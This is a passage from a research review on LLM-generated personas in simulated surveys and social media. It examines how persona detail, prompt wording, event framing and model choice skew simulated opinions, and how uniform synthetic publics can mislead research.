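Survey respondents give limited detail about themselves, and many researchers have a model invent the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested the effect of adding invented detail. Their simplest personas gave only age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data. For the second type, a model added facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories. The third type added subjective traits, including ideology and political views, and the fourth was a free-form description. The researchers generated about a million personas with six open models and used the personas to simulate American elections and opinion surveys.

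When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast the votes, the census-only version came closest to the actual 2024 election result. The more the model wrote, the further left the electorate moved, until the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, although the model's training data probably included those results. The general pattern remained when each model voted as personas written by the other models, so the shift didn't come only from models responding to their own writing.

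The descriptions also became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think this cheerful, emotional language helps explain the drift. A simpler possibility is that the models invented too many liberals, since the third version let them choose each person's politics. Comparing the invented party affiliations in each state with survey figures would show how much of the drift this explains.

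Either way, a model's default tone can enter a simulation through the persona, before anyone asks for a vote or a post. That complicates the dispute over whether the model or the prompt causes the bias, because here a model wrote much of the prompt. A researcher who gave the personas to six models and got six left-leaning electorates might blame those models when the bias was already in the personas.

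The error also differs from the one Michailidis and colleagues found. Sentences from real survey answers pushed the two parties too far apart, while model-written details moved the whole electorate to the left. Calling both "persona bias" would hide that they need different corrections.

### Crossing models with prompts

The effect of a prompt can also depend on the model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They gave the same persona in different formats, including prose, a bulleted list and a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's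 rate by 1 point.

Cooperation in a game is a long way from partisanship in a post, but the result exposes a problem with asking whether the model or the prompt is to blame. Suppose the share of partisan replies exceeds the human share by these amounts:

| | Full persona | Persona without partisan sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 points | 5 points |
| Model B | 10 points | 5 points |

Deleting the sentences from the full persona reduces the excess by 35 points for model A and 5 points for model B. Replacing model A with model B reduces it by 30 points with the full persona and has no effect with the shortened persona. Because the effect of the prompt depends on the model, the excess can't be divided into one fixed share for the prompt and another for the model.

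Michailidis and colleagues propose a checklist of eight practices that would make such patterns easier to find. They say researchers should publish the exact persona prompt and the rules for turning data into sentences. Researchers should also separate a user's private persona from what other users can see, and say which attributes are meant as instructions for behaviour. They should measure each attribute's effect alone and in combination, try other wordings of the same content, compare the results with several real-world benchmarks, and repeat the work on several models. Finally, they should vary whatever the conclusion is about. Nudo and colleagues published their prompts and tested six models, but they would also need more than two prompts to draw a conclusion about prompt design.

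An experiment on the text of posts could settle much of the dispute. Participants would answer a political survey, including questions about how much they cared, and agree to share their real posts. Each model would reply to the same tweets that the participants had replied to. The personas would include or omit love and hate lists, party identity and past vote in every combination, making eight versions. Each version would be tested with no posting history, with 30 of the person's political posts, and with 30 posts drawn at random from everything the person had written. Writing each prompt both as prose and as a list would give 48 prompts.

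Using four models would give 192 combinations, and 500 replies for each would come to 96,000 posts, fewer texts than Elbouanani and colleagues generated. Two of the models should be the pre-trained and chat versions of the same system, to isolate the effect of later training. A smaller set of prompts could add stance instructions that agree or conflict with the persona.

If Nudo and colleagues are right, the excess partisanship should be about the same size however the prompt describes the speaker, and change mainly with the model and its training. If Michailidis and colleagues are right, it should shrink in every model as partisan sentences are removed, and random posts should produce less of it than political ones. Under the salience hypothesis, stating how much each person cares about politics should also reduce the excess most for those who care least.

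The answer could still differ between features of a post. DeepSeek V3 overused hashtags even with only the numeric label, so deleting partisan sentences from the prompt might correct the side its replies take without reducing the hashtags.

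## What an event description or a conversation adds

An event description can make simulated posts better informed, but it can also make them more alike, because researchers often give every speaker the same one. If a researcher simulates 500 residents of Marlow Bay, each prompt has its own persona, with an age, job and party, but all 500 may contain the same sentence about the council's 5-to-4 vote.

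### Facts, vocabulary and framing

A model's training data can't cover a vote held after training ended, so without a description the model can only post about rent caps in general. If the description contains "cap", that word also becomes more likely than "limit", "freeze" or "controls" in every speaker's post.

The choice among such words can express an opinion. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The average answer moved 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side whose terms the question used. Changing the terms reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. Questions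 with a built-in political assumption, such as pressure on public services, moved the answers by 1.14 points. The models answered as assistants, with no persona to hold them to a view.

Even the order of names may affect the output. In *Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents* (2025), simulated users wrote hashtags about a Philippine election, and most of the hashtags centred on the candidate the text listed first. Swapping the names would show whether the position or the candidate was responsible.

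Fu and colleagues tried to avoid framing by telling GPT-4.1 to leave words such as "greedy" and "unfair" out of their news items, and they used the same items in every condition. So differences between personas don't come from the event text, but the experiment also can't show what effect that text has.

Giving everyone the same event description also makes it harder to measure how varied the posts are. Suppose two simulated residents each write a post with 12 different content words, and both use "council", "voted", "cap" and "rises". They share 4 of 20 distinct words, an overlap of 0.20. If all four words came from the description, removing them reduces the overlap to 0. Real residents would have heard about the vote from different headlines and neighbours, so some of the overlap comes from the researcher's prompt. But removing all four words overcorrects, because real residents would also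 write "council".

Simulated users also share text when they read the same posts by other users. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, compared simulated users who saw only a topic with others who also saw a feed of their peers' most-liked posts. The feed made the wording of the final posts more alike, but only by about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

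### Posts about *Roe v. Wade* and a suicide hotline

Marigliano and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write as 537 American and Canadian personas about two events of 2022, the reversal of *Roe v. Wade* and the introduction of 988 as the American suicide hotline number. The model wrote ten posts per persona about each event under each of five prompts, 53,700 in total. Between rounds, the researchers showed each persona posts by its neighbours in a simulated network.

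Every prompt contained a description of the event, news excerpts, the persona's demographic details and political leaning, and numbers for the persona's stance on the event and the event's importance. The barest prompt stopped there. The fullest added moral values, personality traits and a set of emotion scores calculated for the event. For anger, disgust, sadness and fear, the calculation was

event score = baseline score − 0.25 × importance × stance

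where importance runs from 0 to 1 and stance from −1 (opposed) to +1 (supportive). The baseline came from the personality traits. One far-left American had a stance of −0.965 on the ruling, with an importance of 0.81, so each of his negative emotions rose by 0.20. Joy, trust and anticipation moved by the same amount in the opposite direction.

In the posts about *Roe v. Wade*, the average fear score rose from 0.06 with the least detailed prompt to 0.46 with the most detailed, and sadness rose from 0.10 to 0.57. Anger fell from 0.23 to 0.10. The formula changes all three emotions equally, so it doesn't explain why anger fell while the other two rose. GPT-4o-mini may have expressed a mixture of negative cues as the more polite emotions, fear and sadness, as the default-tone view would predict.

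For the hotline, the neutral score fell from 0.68 to 0.02 and joy rose from 0.07 to 0.44. The size of these changes is doubtful, however, because the study also measures each emotion as a share of the total, and by that measure neutral fell only from 0.18 to 0.13 and joy was just 0.09 with the fullest prompt.

The study's title refers to event-conditioned emotion, but its ablation removed only psychological cues. Every prompt included the event description, so the effect of the description itself is unknown.

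A model can also score higher on two of the quality measures by following the prompt. Topical relevance is the share of the event description's ten main keywords that also appear among the post's own keywords. It rose from 0.41 to 0.58. A post that copied the description would score well on this measure, while a real user's "50 years, gone" would score badly. Persona consistency compares a post's emotions with those the researchers calculated from the persona's traits. Marigliano and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score doesn't make a post more like a person's.

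They therefore compared the posts written with the fullest prompt to Facebook users' reactions to links about the same events, and added a comparison for Covid-19 vaccines. Facebook's buttons, such as "Love", "Haha", "Sorry" and "Angry", don't match the classifier's eight emotions, so the researchers compared trends across age, gender and politics.

| Subject | Where personas and Facebook users agreed | Where they differed |
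|---|---|---|
| *Roe v. Wade* | Less anger with age, more anger on the left | Right-leaning users clicked "Haha" more, while right-leaning personas were simply less emotional |
| 988 hotline | More sadness with age, small political differences | Personas spread their responses over more emotions |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Same direction of political split, less sadness among men | Facebook users were much more polarised, and age trends were less smooth |

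The political agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts stated each persona's leaning and stance. The age trends are stronger evidence, because the emotion formula has no term for age. But nobody compared posts from the barest prompt with Facebook, so it is unclear whether the extra cues made the posts more like what people write. The cues probably made the level of anger less realistic, since Marigliano and colleagues found too little anger in posts from the fullest prompt, and posts from the barest prompt had more than twice as much.

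A click is also a poor benchmark for a post, because someone who clicks "Sorry" on a story about abortion might write a furious comment underneath it.

### Rewriting one message in a conversation

A thread describes an event and also shows how other people have reacted to it. The thread-only prompts in Cirulli and colleagues' election study produced mostly neutral comments, but the researchers never changed the thread. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) changed 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*.

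They hid a user's final comment and asked GPT-5.2 to predict whether the user would end up positive, neutral or negative towards the AI model under discussion. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrote the last message by somebody else, and GPT-5.2 predicted again. Coding the labels as +1, 0 and −1 gave an average of 0.179 for the original conversations. The rewritten messages changed it as follows:

| New version of the message | Average shift in points | Shift relative to 0.179 |
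|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 | −4.0% |
| Explanation that answers the user's concerns | +0.031 | +17.5% |
| Added arguments | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| Meme | +0.088 | +49.3% |

The 44.8 per cent is the change relative to the starting average, not a share of users. The average would shift by 0.080 if 8 users in 100 moved one step, from negative to neutral or from neutral to positive, and nobody else moved. The percentages depend heavily on the starting point. Added arguments moved the average by similar amounts for Claude (0.113) and Llama (0.125), but the percentages were 48.4 and 93.9 because the Llama conversations started closer to zero.

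The output was a stance label, so the study doesn't show how a simulated user's wording would change. It also didn't measure any change in human opinion. The original predictions were 78 per cent accurate, but they were checked against labels that a model had assigned after reading the hidden comment. A smaller replication with 1,200 conversations included universal basic income, which is closer to party politics. On that topic, added arguments moved the average by 0.047 and memes moved it by 0.041.

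Zhang and colleagues ask whether simulated stances are too sensitive to context, but their instructions encouraged much of the movement. They told Gemini to add arguments that would persuade the user, and told GPT-5.2 to consider how the discussion might influence the user. Ignoring new arguments would have violated those instructions. The paraphrases are a better test of instability, and they barely changed the average.

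Individual stance labels can change even when the average is stable. When Zhang and colleagues regenerated the added arguments with more randomness or reworded instructions, about 13 per cent of the labels changed. With paraphrases, 7 to 8 per cent changed. This instability matters more when simulating a single user than when reporting only the average.

### How far people move

People also respond to events and arguments, so it is not necessarily a fault when a model's output changes with context. A simulated tenant who never reacted to the Marlow Bay vote would be unrealistic. To tell whether a model is being realistic or unstable, researchers need to show people and models the same change in context and compare their responses.

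Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used LLM personas to repeat an earlier experiment in which Americans read news-style passages about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated federal spending. Reading a passage moved people's ratings of spending on its subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ratings from demographic personas moved by 0.64 with Qwen3.8-27B and 0.45 with Gemma 4. Qwen's effects across passages and subjects had a correlation of 0.85 with the human effects, so its ratings shifted in a similar pattern, but about six times as much.

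The persona affected the size of the reaction. Bang and colleagues built other personas that included political engagement, personal values and lasting disagreements with the person's own party. These moved by 0.39 to 0.48 with Qwen and 0.31 with Gemma, which was still several times too far. A persona with few details may give a model little besides the latest news to base its response on.

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) softened the emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, for example by changing "attack" to "criticism". This had no effect on how 176 Republicans judged the headlines, but it did affect Republicans simulated with six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. A deeper rewrite, which changed how the headline framed the issue, made real conservatives more trusting. Simulated conservatives generally became more trusting too, in some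 cases by more than the real ones. Three of the models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the rewrite.

Conversations produce a similar excess. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 open models the demographic and personality profiles of 341 people and showed each simulated person the same peer opinions on immigration or fuel that the real one had seen. Among the real people, the correlation between distance from peers and change of opinion was 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for the smallest Llama, and about zero for the remaining one, a small Qwen model.

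These results suggest that the models overreact, usually moving in the right direction but too far. Researchers can't correct for this by dividing by a constant, because the excess differs between models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) also found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but that the sizes varied from model to model. All four comparisons used ratings, and whether a simulated partisan's posts overreact to an event in the same way is untested.

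### Crossing the event with the speaker

No published experiment appears to vary both the wording of an event and the persona, in every combination, and then measure the posts. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied wording and the user's biography, but in separate tests.

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) use the closest design in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*. They took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, removed the names, and had gpt-oss-20b judge them as 791 personas. Each persona judged each of its assigned posts four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. Naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, and naming Santiago Abascal of the radical right lowered it by 0.19. Left-wing personas penalised Sánchez least, and right-wing personas penalised Feijóo least.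 Because the text stayed the same, these differences must come from the names and how each persona responded to them.

The same approach would work for generated posts. In outline, a post's score for stance, anger or any other feature is

score = average + speaker effect + wording effect + speaker-by-wording effect + noise

Suppose changing "rent cap" to "price controls" raises opposition from 70 to 75 per cent among simulated landlords and from 20 to 45 per cent among simulated tenants. The new wording adds 5 points for landlords and 25 for tenants, so the speaker-by-wording effect is 20 points. If real tenants moved by only 3 points, the simulated tenants' answers would depend too much on the prompt's wording and too little on their persona.

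A full experiment could use six event texts: the topic alone, the bare facts, a paraphrase of those facts, the facts in supporters' words, the facts in opponents' words, and a different real headline for each speaker. Crossing these with five speaker prompts (no persona and two personas from each side) gives 30 combinations. Generating ten posts per combination for each of 40 events, with each of four models, would produce 48,000 posts, fewer than Marigliano and colleagues generated. The experiment would have to leave out the stance and emotion numbers that they put in every prompt, because those numbers specify how the model should react.

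People who match the personas would also write posts, each after reading one of the texts, assigned at random. Their posts would show how much each change of wording should affect what a landlord or a tenant writes, and how many words people copy from a description when they all read the same one. The condition that gives each speaker a different headline would then help explain any remaining sameness in the simulated posts. If those posts became as varied as people's, the shared description would be the likely cause. If they stayed alike, the likely cause would be the model or the personas.

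## Whether many personas produce a varied public

A researcher can give one model a thousand personas and treat the simulated speakers as a population, called a synthetic public. The speakers' individual errors may not cancel out, and the speakers can be too similar even when each has a different name, age and job.

### Words, opinions and bundles

Speakers can be uniform in three ways. They may use the same words. They may hold the same opinions, even if they word them differently. Or their opinions on unrelated issues may be so closely linked that anyone who knows a speaker's party can guess them all.

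When a simulated public is split into opposing groups, it is easy to miss that everyone within a group holds the same set of views. Suppose half of Marlow Bay's residents are on the left and half on the right. On the left, 70 per cent support a rent cap and 70 per cent support a new bus lane. On the right, 30 per cent support each. Within each side, knowing a person's view of the rent cap doesn't help predict their view of the bus lane. A simulation of the town might instead have everyone on the left support both and everyone on the right oppose both.

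| | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Support the cap | 50% | 50% |
| Support the bus lane | 50% | 50% |
| Support one and oppose the other | 42% | 0% |
| Variance in views of the cap explained by side | 16% | 100% |
| Correlation between the two views | 0.16 | 1 |

The simulation contains only two kinds of person, but a poll on either issue would make it look perfectly accurate, and its residents seem to disagree more fiercely than the real ones.

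Each kind of uniformity needs its own measure, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared detailed personas with coarse ones in models of several sizes. Personas raised lexical diversity, especially in the larger models, but the extra detail brought no noticeable gain. In Nudo and colleagues' study, however, the models' vocabulary still narrowed as replies accumulated.

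### How much a longer persona adds

The same seems to be true of opinions. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 open-ended questions to seven models in March and April 2026. The models included GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from real conversations with a chatbot, and one was about what was wrong with capitalism.

Yao wrote 20 personas in four lengths. The shortest was a role, giving only an occupation such as elementary school teacher. The second added a name, age, race, gender and location. The third added education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning, and the longest added a life story of about 150 words. The models also answered with no persona, making five levels of detail.

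Yao crossed these levels with three designs. In the first, each persona answered once. In the second, an interview, each persona answered and was then asked twice what else it thought about the topic. In the third, a discussion, five personas talked for three rounds and could read one another's replies.

Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, then extracted the separate opinions from every answer. The main measure was the mean pairwise distance,

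mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of opinions

where similarity is close to 1 for two opinions that mean nearly the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose two residents say in different words that the rent cap protects tenants, and another says that landlords will sell up. If the three similarities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the distances are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and their mean is 0.6.

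These are the averages for the six models that completed every condition:

| Persona | Single answer | Interview | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Occupation | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| Plus basic demographics | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.697 |
| Plus income, religion, politics and so on | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
| Plus life story | 0.684 | 0.730 | 0.717 |

One sentence about an occupation produced 78 to 94 per cent of the gain from the longest persona. Adding basic demographics lowered the average in all three designs, though not for every model. In a small blind test, human judges also found the occupation answers broader in 38 per cent of judgements and the demographic ones broader in 29 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

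Yao suggests that extra attributes may push a model towards a stereotype, but the wording of the prompts offers a simpler explanation. The sample occupation prompt ends by telling the model to respond from that perspective, while the sample demographic prompt has no such instruction. If the other prompts followed the same pattern, the second step added facts about the persona but also removed the instruction to respond from its perspective.

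Raising the model's temperature setting, which makes it choose unlikely words more often, had a negligible effect, as did asking for diverse perspectives. Assigning personality types, such as sceptical or warm, produced about 37 per cent of the gain from assigning an occupation.

Changing the design had a greater effect, as the interviews and discussions produced mostly different opinions. On average, 79 per cent of the clusters of similar opinions from one design had no close match in the other, compared with 29 per cent when Yao randomly split the opinions from a single design.

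These results may not carry over well to posts. With the longest persona, an answer contained about ten opinions, while a 40-word post has room for one or two. The measure also pools all the opinions, so personas that each list ten separate considerations raise the score even if all 20 list the same ten. That may be why the interviews did well, since their follow-up questions prompt each speaker to say something new. Distance in meaning is also a poor guide to disagreement, since a claim and its denial may be scored as close in meaning. Yao had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 0.68 is too uniform, too varied or about right.

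### Fifteen models under one video

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline by comparing AI-generated comments with real ones. The researchers collected top-ranked comments from 2018 and 2019 on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos, about half of them from news channels. They then generated comments on the same videos with 35 models from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some sets of generated comments came from a single model and others from up to about 15.

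In half the conditions, each request also assigned an aspect, a way of responding to the video. For a phone review, one aspect was technical comparison and another was the short in-jokes of a fan community. An aspect differs from a persona because it specifies the kind of comment to write but not who is writing it.

Human comments were the most varied on every measure. Assigning aspects increased variety in meaning and wording more than adding models did, and a single model without aspects was the least varied in both. In tone, which included sentiment, humour and sarcasm, several models without aspects came closest to the human level of variety, but giving them aspects brought their mix of tones closer to the human mix. Varying the temperature and similar settings of one model added almost no variety, which agrees with Yao's result.

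Adding models brought a quick improvement that soon levelled off. Simple arithmetic explains why. If K models contribute equally, the expected distance between two random comments is

(1/K) × distance within a model + (1 − 1/K) × distance between models

Suppose two comments by the same model are 0.40 apart on average and two by different models are 0.50 apart. The average distance between comments is then 0.40 with one model, 0.45 with two, 0.48 with five and 0.493 with fifteen. Adding more models cannot raise it above 0.50 unless the new ones differ more from the others than the old ones did. If people's comments are 0.60 apart, the models' comments will still be less varied. Tripto and colleagues also found that models from one provider resembled each other more than models from different providers, so five versions of one company's model add less variety than five companies' models.

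Diversity also depends on the size of the set. In small sets, the generated comments were sometimes at least as varied as human ones, but their diversity fell faster as the set grew. Human judges rated the comments from several models with aspects almost as diverse as real ones, but this favorable result is weaker because they saw only ten comments per video. A reader who sees ten posts from a synthetic public might not notice that a thousand of its posts repeat a few ideas.

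Tripto and colleagues derived the aspects from the human comments on the same videos, so the models received an outline of what people had said. On newer videos, where a model invented the aspects, the gap between human and generated comments was similar. The researchers also removed toxic comments from the human set and kept only highly ranked ones, which probably made people look less varied than they are. For political posts, the missing hostility may be the hardest part for models to match.

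### Beliefs that fit together too well

None of these measures can detect whether one person's opinions align too neatly, because they compare texts without tracking which opinions belong to the same person. Surveys can detect this because each respondent answers many questions.

In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) gave demographic personas to 28 models. They compared the models' answers to 52 attitude questions with those of respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Among other things, they measured the share of variation that lies along a single line, such as left to right. For two equally varied questions with a positive correlation r, that share is (1 + r)/2, so it would be 58 per cent for Marlow Bay's real residents and 100 per cent for the simulated ones.

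The personas' beliefs were much more tightly linked than the respondents'. Holding the traits in the persona constant weakened these links far more for models than for people, so the models evidently derived many of their answers from the same few traits. They also exaggerated the main line of disagreement and missed smaller patterns that cut across it. Suchecki and Florès found something similar in Europe. People's answers to their 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, but answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5-mini varied along only about five.

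Bang and colleagues measured the role of party more directly. On a survey of 622 Americans about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, they compared the answers of personas with those of real respondents. A value of 1 would mean that the two were equal:

| Simulated value divided by human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
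| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The Marlow Bay pattern also appears in real data, with parties too far apart and their members too alike. GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models, did worst. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one reply and could keep its answers consistent, while the other two models answered one question at a time. Still, the human respondents also answered the questions together, and their answers were far less consistent than the model's.

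The usual remedies of higher temperatures, requests for mixed views and longer backstories lowered the correlations between opinions, but they did so by making the answers more random. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1 per cent of their answers changed sides. With Qwen and these remedies, 15 to 18 per cent did. If a landlord persona opposes the rent cap in one post and supports it in the next, the posts become more varied, but the simulated town still has the same kinds of landlord.

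### What happens when the speakers interact

Simulated users on a platform also read one another's posts, which could make them more alike or drive them apart. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) built a small imitation of Twitter based on real tweets about the 2022 Italian election. They used the data to give each of 100 simulated users one of four political affiliations, a toxicity level and an activity level. Over 21 simulated days, the users discussed immigration, civil rights, nuclear power and a benefit for people in poverty. The models were versions of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.2 3B altered not to refuse controversial subjects.

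The posts varied less in tone and toxicity than the real tweets, and their style tended to be neutral. Refusals are unlikely to explain this mildness, since these models had lost much of their tendency to refuse. The simulation also failed to reproduce the pattern of hostility between blocs. Composta and colleagues compared how toxic each bloc was towards each other bloc in the simulation and in the data, and only about 3 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant, no more than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance.

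Their results on who replied to whom are harder to interpret. Some settings had median correlations as high as 0.85 for replies within blocs, yet 91 per cent of all such correlations were not significant. With only four blocs, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual significance test, so failing it is weak evidence about whether the simulated users chose realistic partners.

Opinions drifted towards neutral over the 21 days, whereas the personas in the surveys exaggerated party differences. This may be because the survey personas answered alone, while the Italian ones revised their opinions each day after reading other users. Opinions also drifted towards neutral in a simple mathematical model where people partly average their neighbours' opinions, so the cause may be the repeated revising rather than anything peculiar to Llama. The prompts also encouraged uniformity within blocs,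 because every member received the same summary of the bloc's principles. Blocs that started from the same position on an issue followed exactly the same path.

A much larger case is Chirper, a social network whose users are all language models. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 accounts from April 2023 to May 2024. Most accounts started with a backstory, a persona averaging about 190 tokens (words or parts of words), and then chose what to post and whom to follow.

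GPT-4o Mini labelled the posts that contained political terms and gave 66,281 of them a political position. Of these, 64 per cent were liberal, 25 per cent conservative and 11 per cent moderate. The backstories may also have leaned left, so these shares are not a clean measure of the models' default slant. The conservative posts were angrier and more toxic, and the liberal ones more optimistic. If GPT-4o Mini treated anger as a sign of conservatism, the labelling would have created some of that difference.

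Chirper also shows why one number cannot describe how divided a public is. Homophily is the tendency to connect with similar people. Hashemi and Macy measured it among 1,988 clearly partisan accounts and compared the results with published figures for human networks:

| Measure | Chirper | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Assortativity (0 if links ignore politics, 1 if they never cross sides) | 0.13 | 0.58 |

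The accounts looked more polarised than people but showed much less preference for following accounts that shared their politics. Hashemi and Macy left out accounts with weak or mixed leanings, which probably raised the polarisation score. The low assortativity, which measures that preference, is more informative because it allows for the size of each side. About 84 per cent of these accounts were liberal, so 74 per cent of links would have joined accounts on the same side even if they had followed one another at random.

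The accounts also became more alike. Their posts moved away from their backstories, and accounts that followed each other grew more similar the longer they were connected, with similarity rising about sixfold in a year. The same happened among 4,805 accounts that had no backstory. Over the same period, the posts became easier for a commercial detector to identify as machine-written. Hashemi and Macy interpret the growing similarity between connected accounts as social influence. A drift of the whole network towards a few favourite subjects could produce much the same pattern, and comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs over the same months would help to separate the two explanations. In either case, starting with varied personas did not guarantee a varied network a year later.

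### Coverage and proportion

Some developers treat this as an engineering problem. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue that a synthetic population should first cover the range of possible people, including rare ones. Researchers can then resample it to match any real population.

An automated search rewrote a program that creates personas, keeping the versions whose 25 personas gave the most widely spread answers to questionnaires. Gemma 3 27B generated both the personas and their answers. On ten new questionnaires, the best program scored 0.82 for coverage of the possible answers, compared with 0.73 for personas based on American demographic statistics and 0.65 for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had designed for diversity.

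Yao's results on different designs and Tripto and colleagues' results on several models also suggest that researchers can cover a wider range of posts. That is enough for some purposes, such as testing whether a moderation system can handle unusual posts, where the test needs at least one example of each kind and the proportions hardly matter.

Someone who wants to know what a town thinks needs to know how common each opinion is. If one of 25 personas wants to abolish the Marlow Bay council, the simulation covers that opinion but also assigns it to 4 per cent of the public. Yao acknowledges that coverage does not measure how common a view is, and that the measures could reward implausible or irrelevant opinions. Tripto and colleagues' results on tone show that variety can conflict with realism, since the sets with the wider spread matched people less well.

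Paglieri and colleagues' answer is to resample, but that requires knowing the correct proportions. Published polls give the share of people who support a rent cap and perhaps the share within each party, but they seldom give the share who support the cap, oppose the bus lane and vote for the right. Resampling needs these combined figures because the models get such combinations wrong, and a researcher who already had them would have less need for a simulation.

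Resampling also works badly when a type of person is scarce. Suppose 1,000 simulated residents include only 20 with mixed views on the cap and the bus lane, when the true share is 42 per cent. Each of the 20 has to count 21 times, and each of the others about 0.6 times. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted people who would carry the same information:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

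The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 9,163, or about 109. Weighting cannot add people with mixed views if the simulation contained none. When Bang and colleagues reweighted their personas to match published totals, the error in the correlations between answers barely changed.

Personas worked better when they included lasting disagreements with the person's own party. These disagreements were more common among personas with little interest in politics, because real people who follow politics closely tend to hold more consistent views.

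When Qwen's answers were about as stable as people's, the method had an error in the correlations of 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. Adding hobbies and daily routines in the same format helped much less. This may explain why longer personas did so little in Yao's experiment, where the extra detail was mostly irrelevant to the question. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method beat the alternatives when the researchers adjusted the answers to match overall totals, but not when they matched totals within each party.

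Bang and colleagues tested survey answers, so their method addresses personas whose opinions all follow party lines, but not personas whose posts are worded alike. A hundred conservative personas who each disagree with their party on a different issue might still express that disagreement in the same cheerful sentence with the same hashtags.

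## What uniform synthetic posts mean for research and public debate

Exaggerated or uniform posts on a simulated platform can lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion, even though the researcher knows that every speaker is synthetic. On a real platform, someone reading comments about a rent cap usually can't tell which speakers are synthetic, and such posts can make an opinion look more common than it is.

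### A simulated platform that starts out divided

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used simulated users to test six proposed reforms. Larooij and Törnberg gave GPT-4o-mini 500 personas from the American National Election Studies, including party and ideology, and had a model add occupations and hobbies. During 10,000 steps, the users posted about news headlines, reposted and followed one another. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

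Before any reform, the average E-I index was −0.84, meaning only about 8 per cent of ties crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. More partisan users were slightly more popular, but the correlation of 0.11 explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in followers, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01.

| Reform | Ties between the parties | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
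|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Little change | Much lower | Larger |
| Fewer of the most reposted posts | Little change | Lower | Little change |
| More posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| More posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | Up from 8 to 13 per cent | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
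| Hidden biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems lie in the basic design of social media, where people repost what provokes them and reposts determine whom others discover and follow. But the personas could also explain the division. In the later ablation study by Michailidis and colleagues, including Törnberg, similar personas formed almost no ties with the other party until the researchers deleted openly partisan sentences.

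Such personas can also make a good reform look useless. If x is the share of posts a user sees from the other party, a is the chance of following an author from the user's own party, and b is the chance of following an opponent, then

share of ties between the parties = x × b / (x × b + (1 − x) × a)

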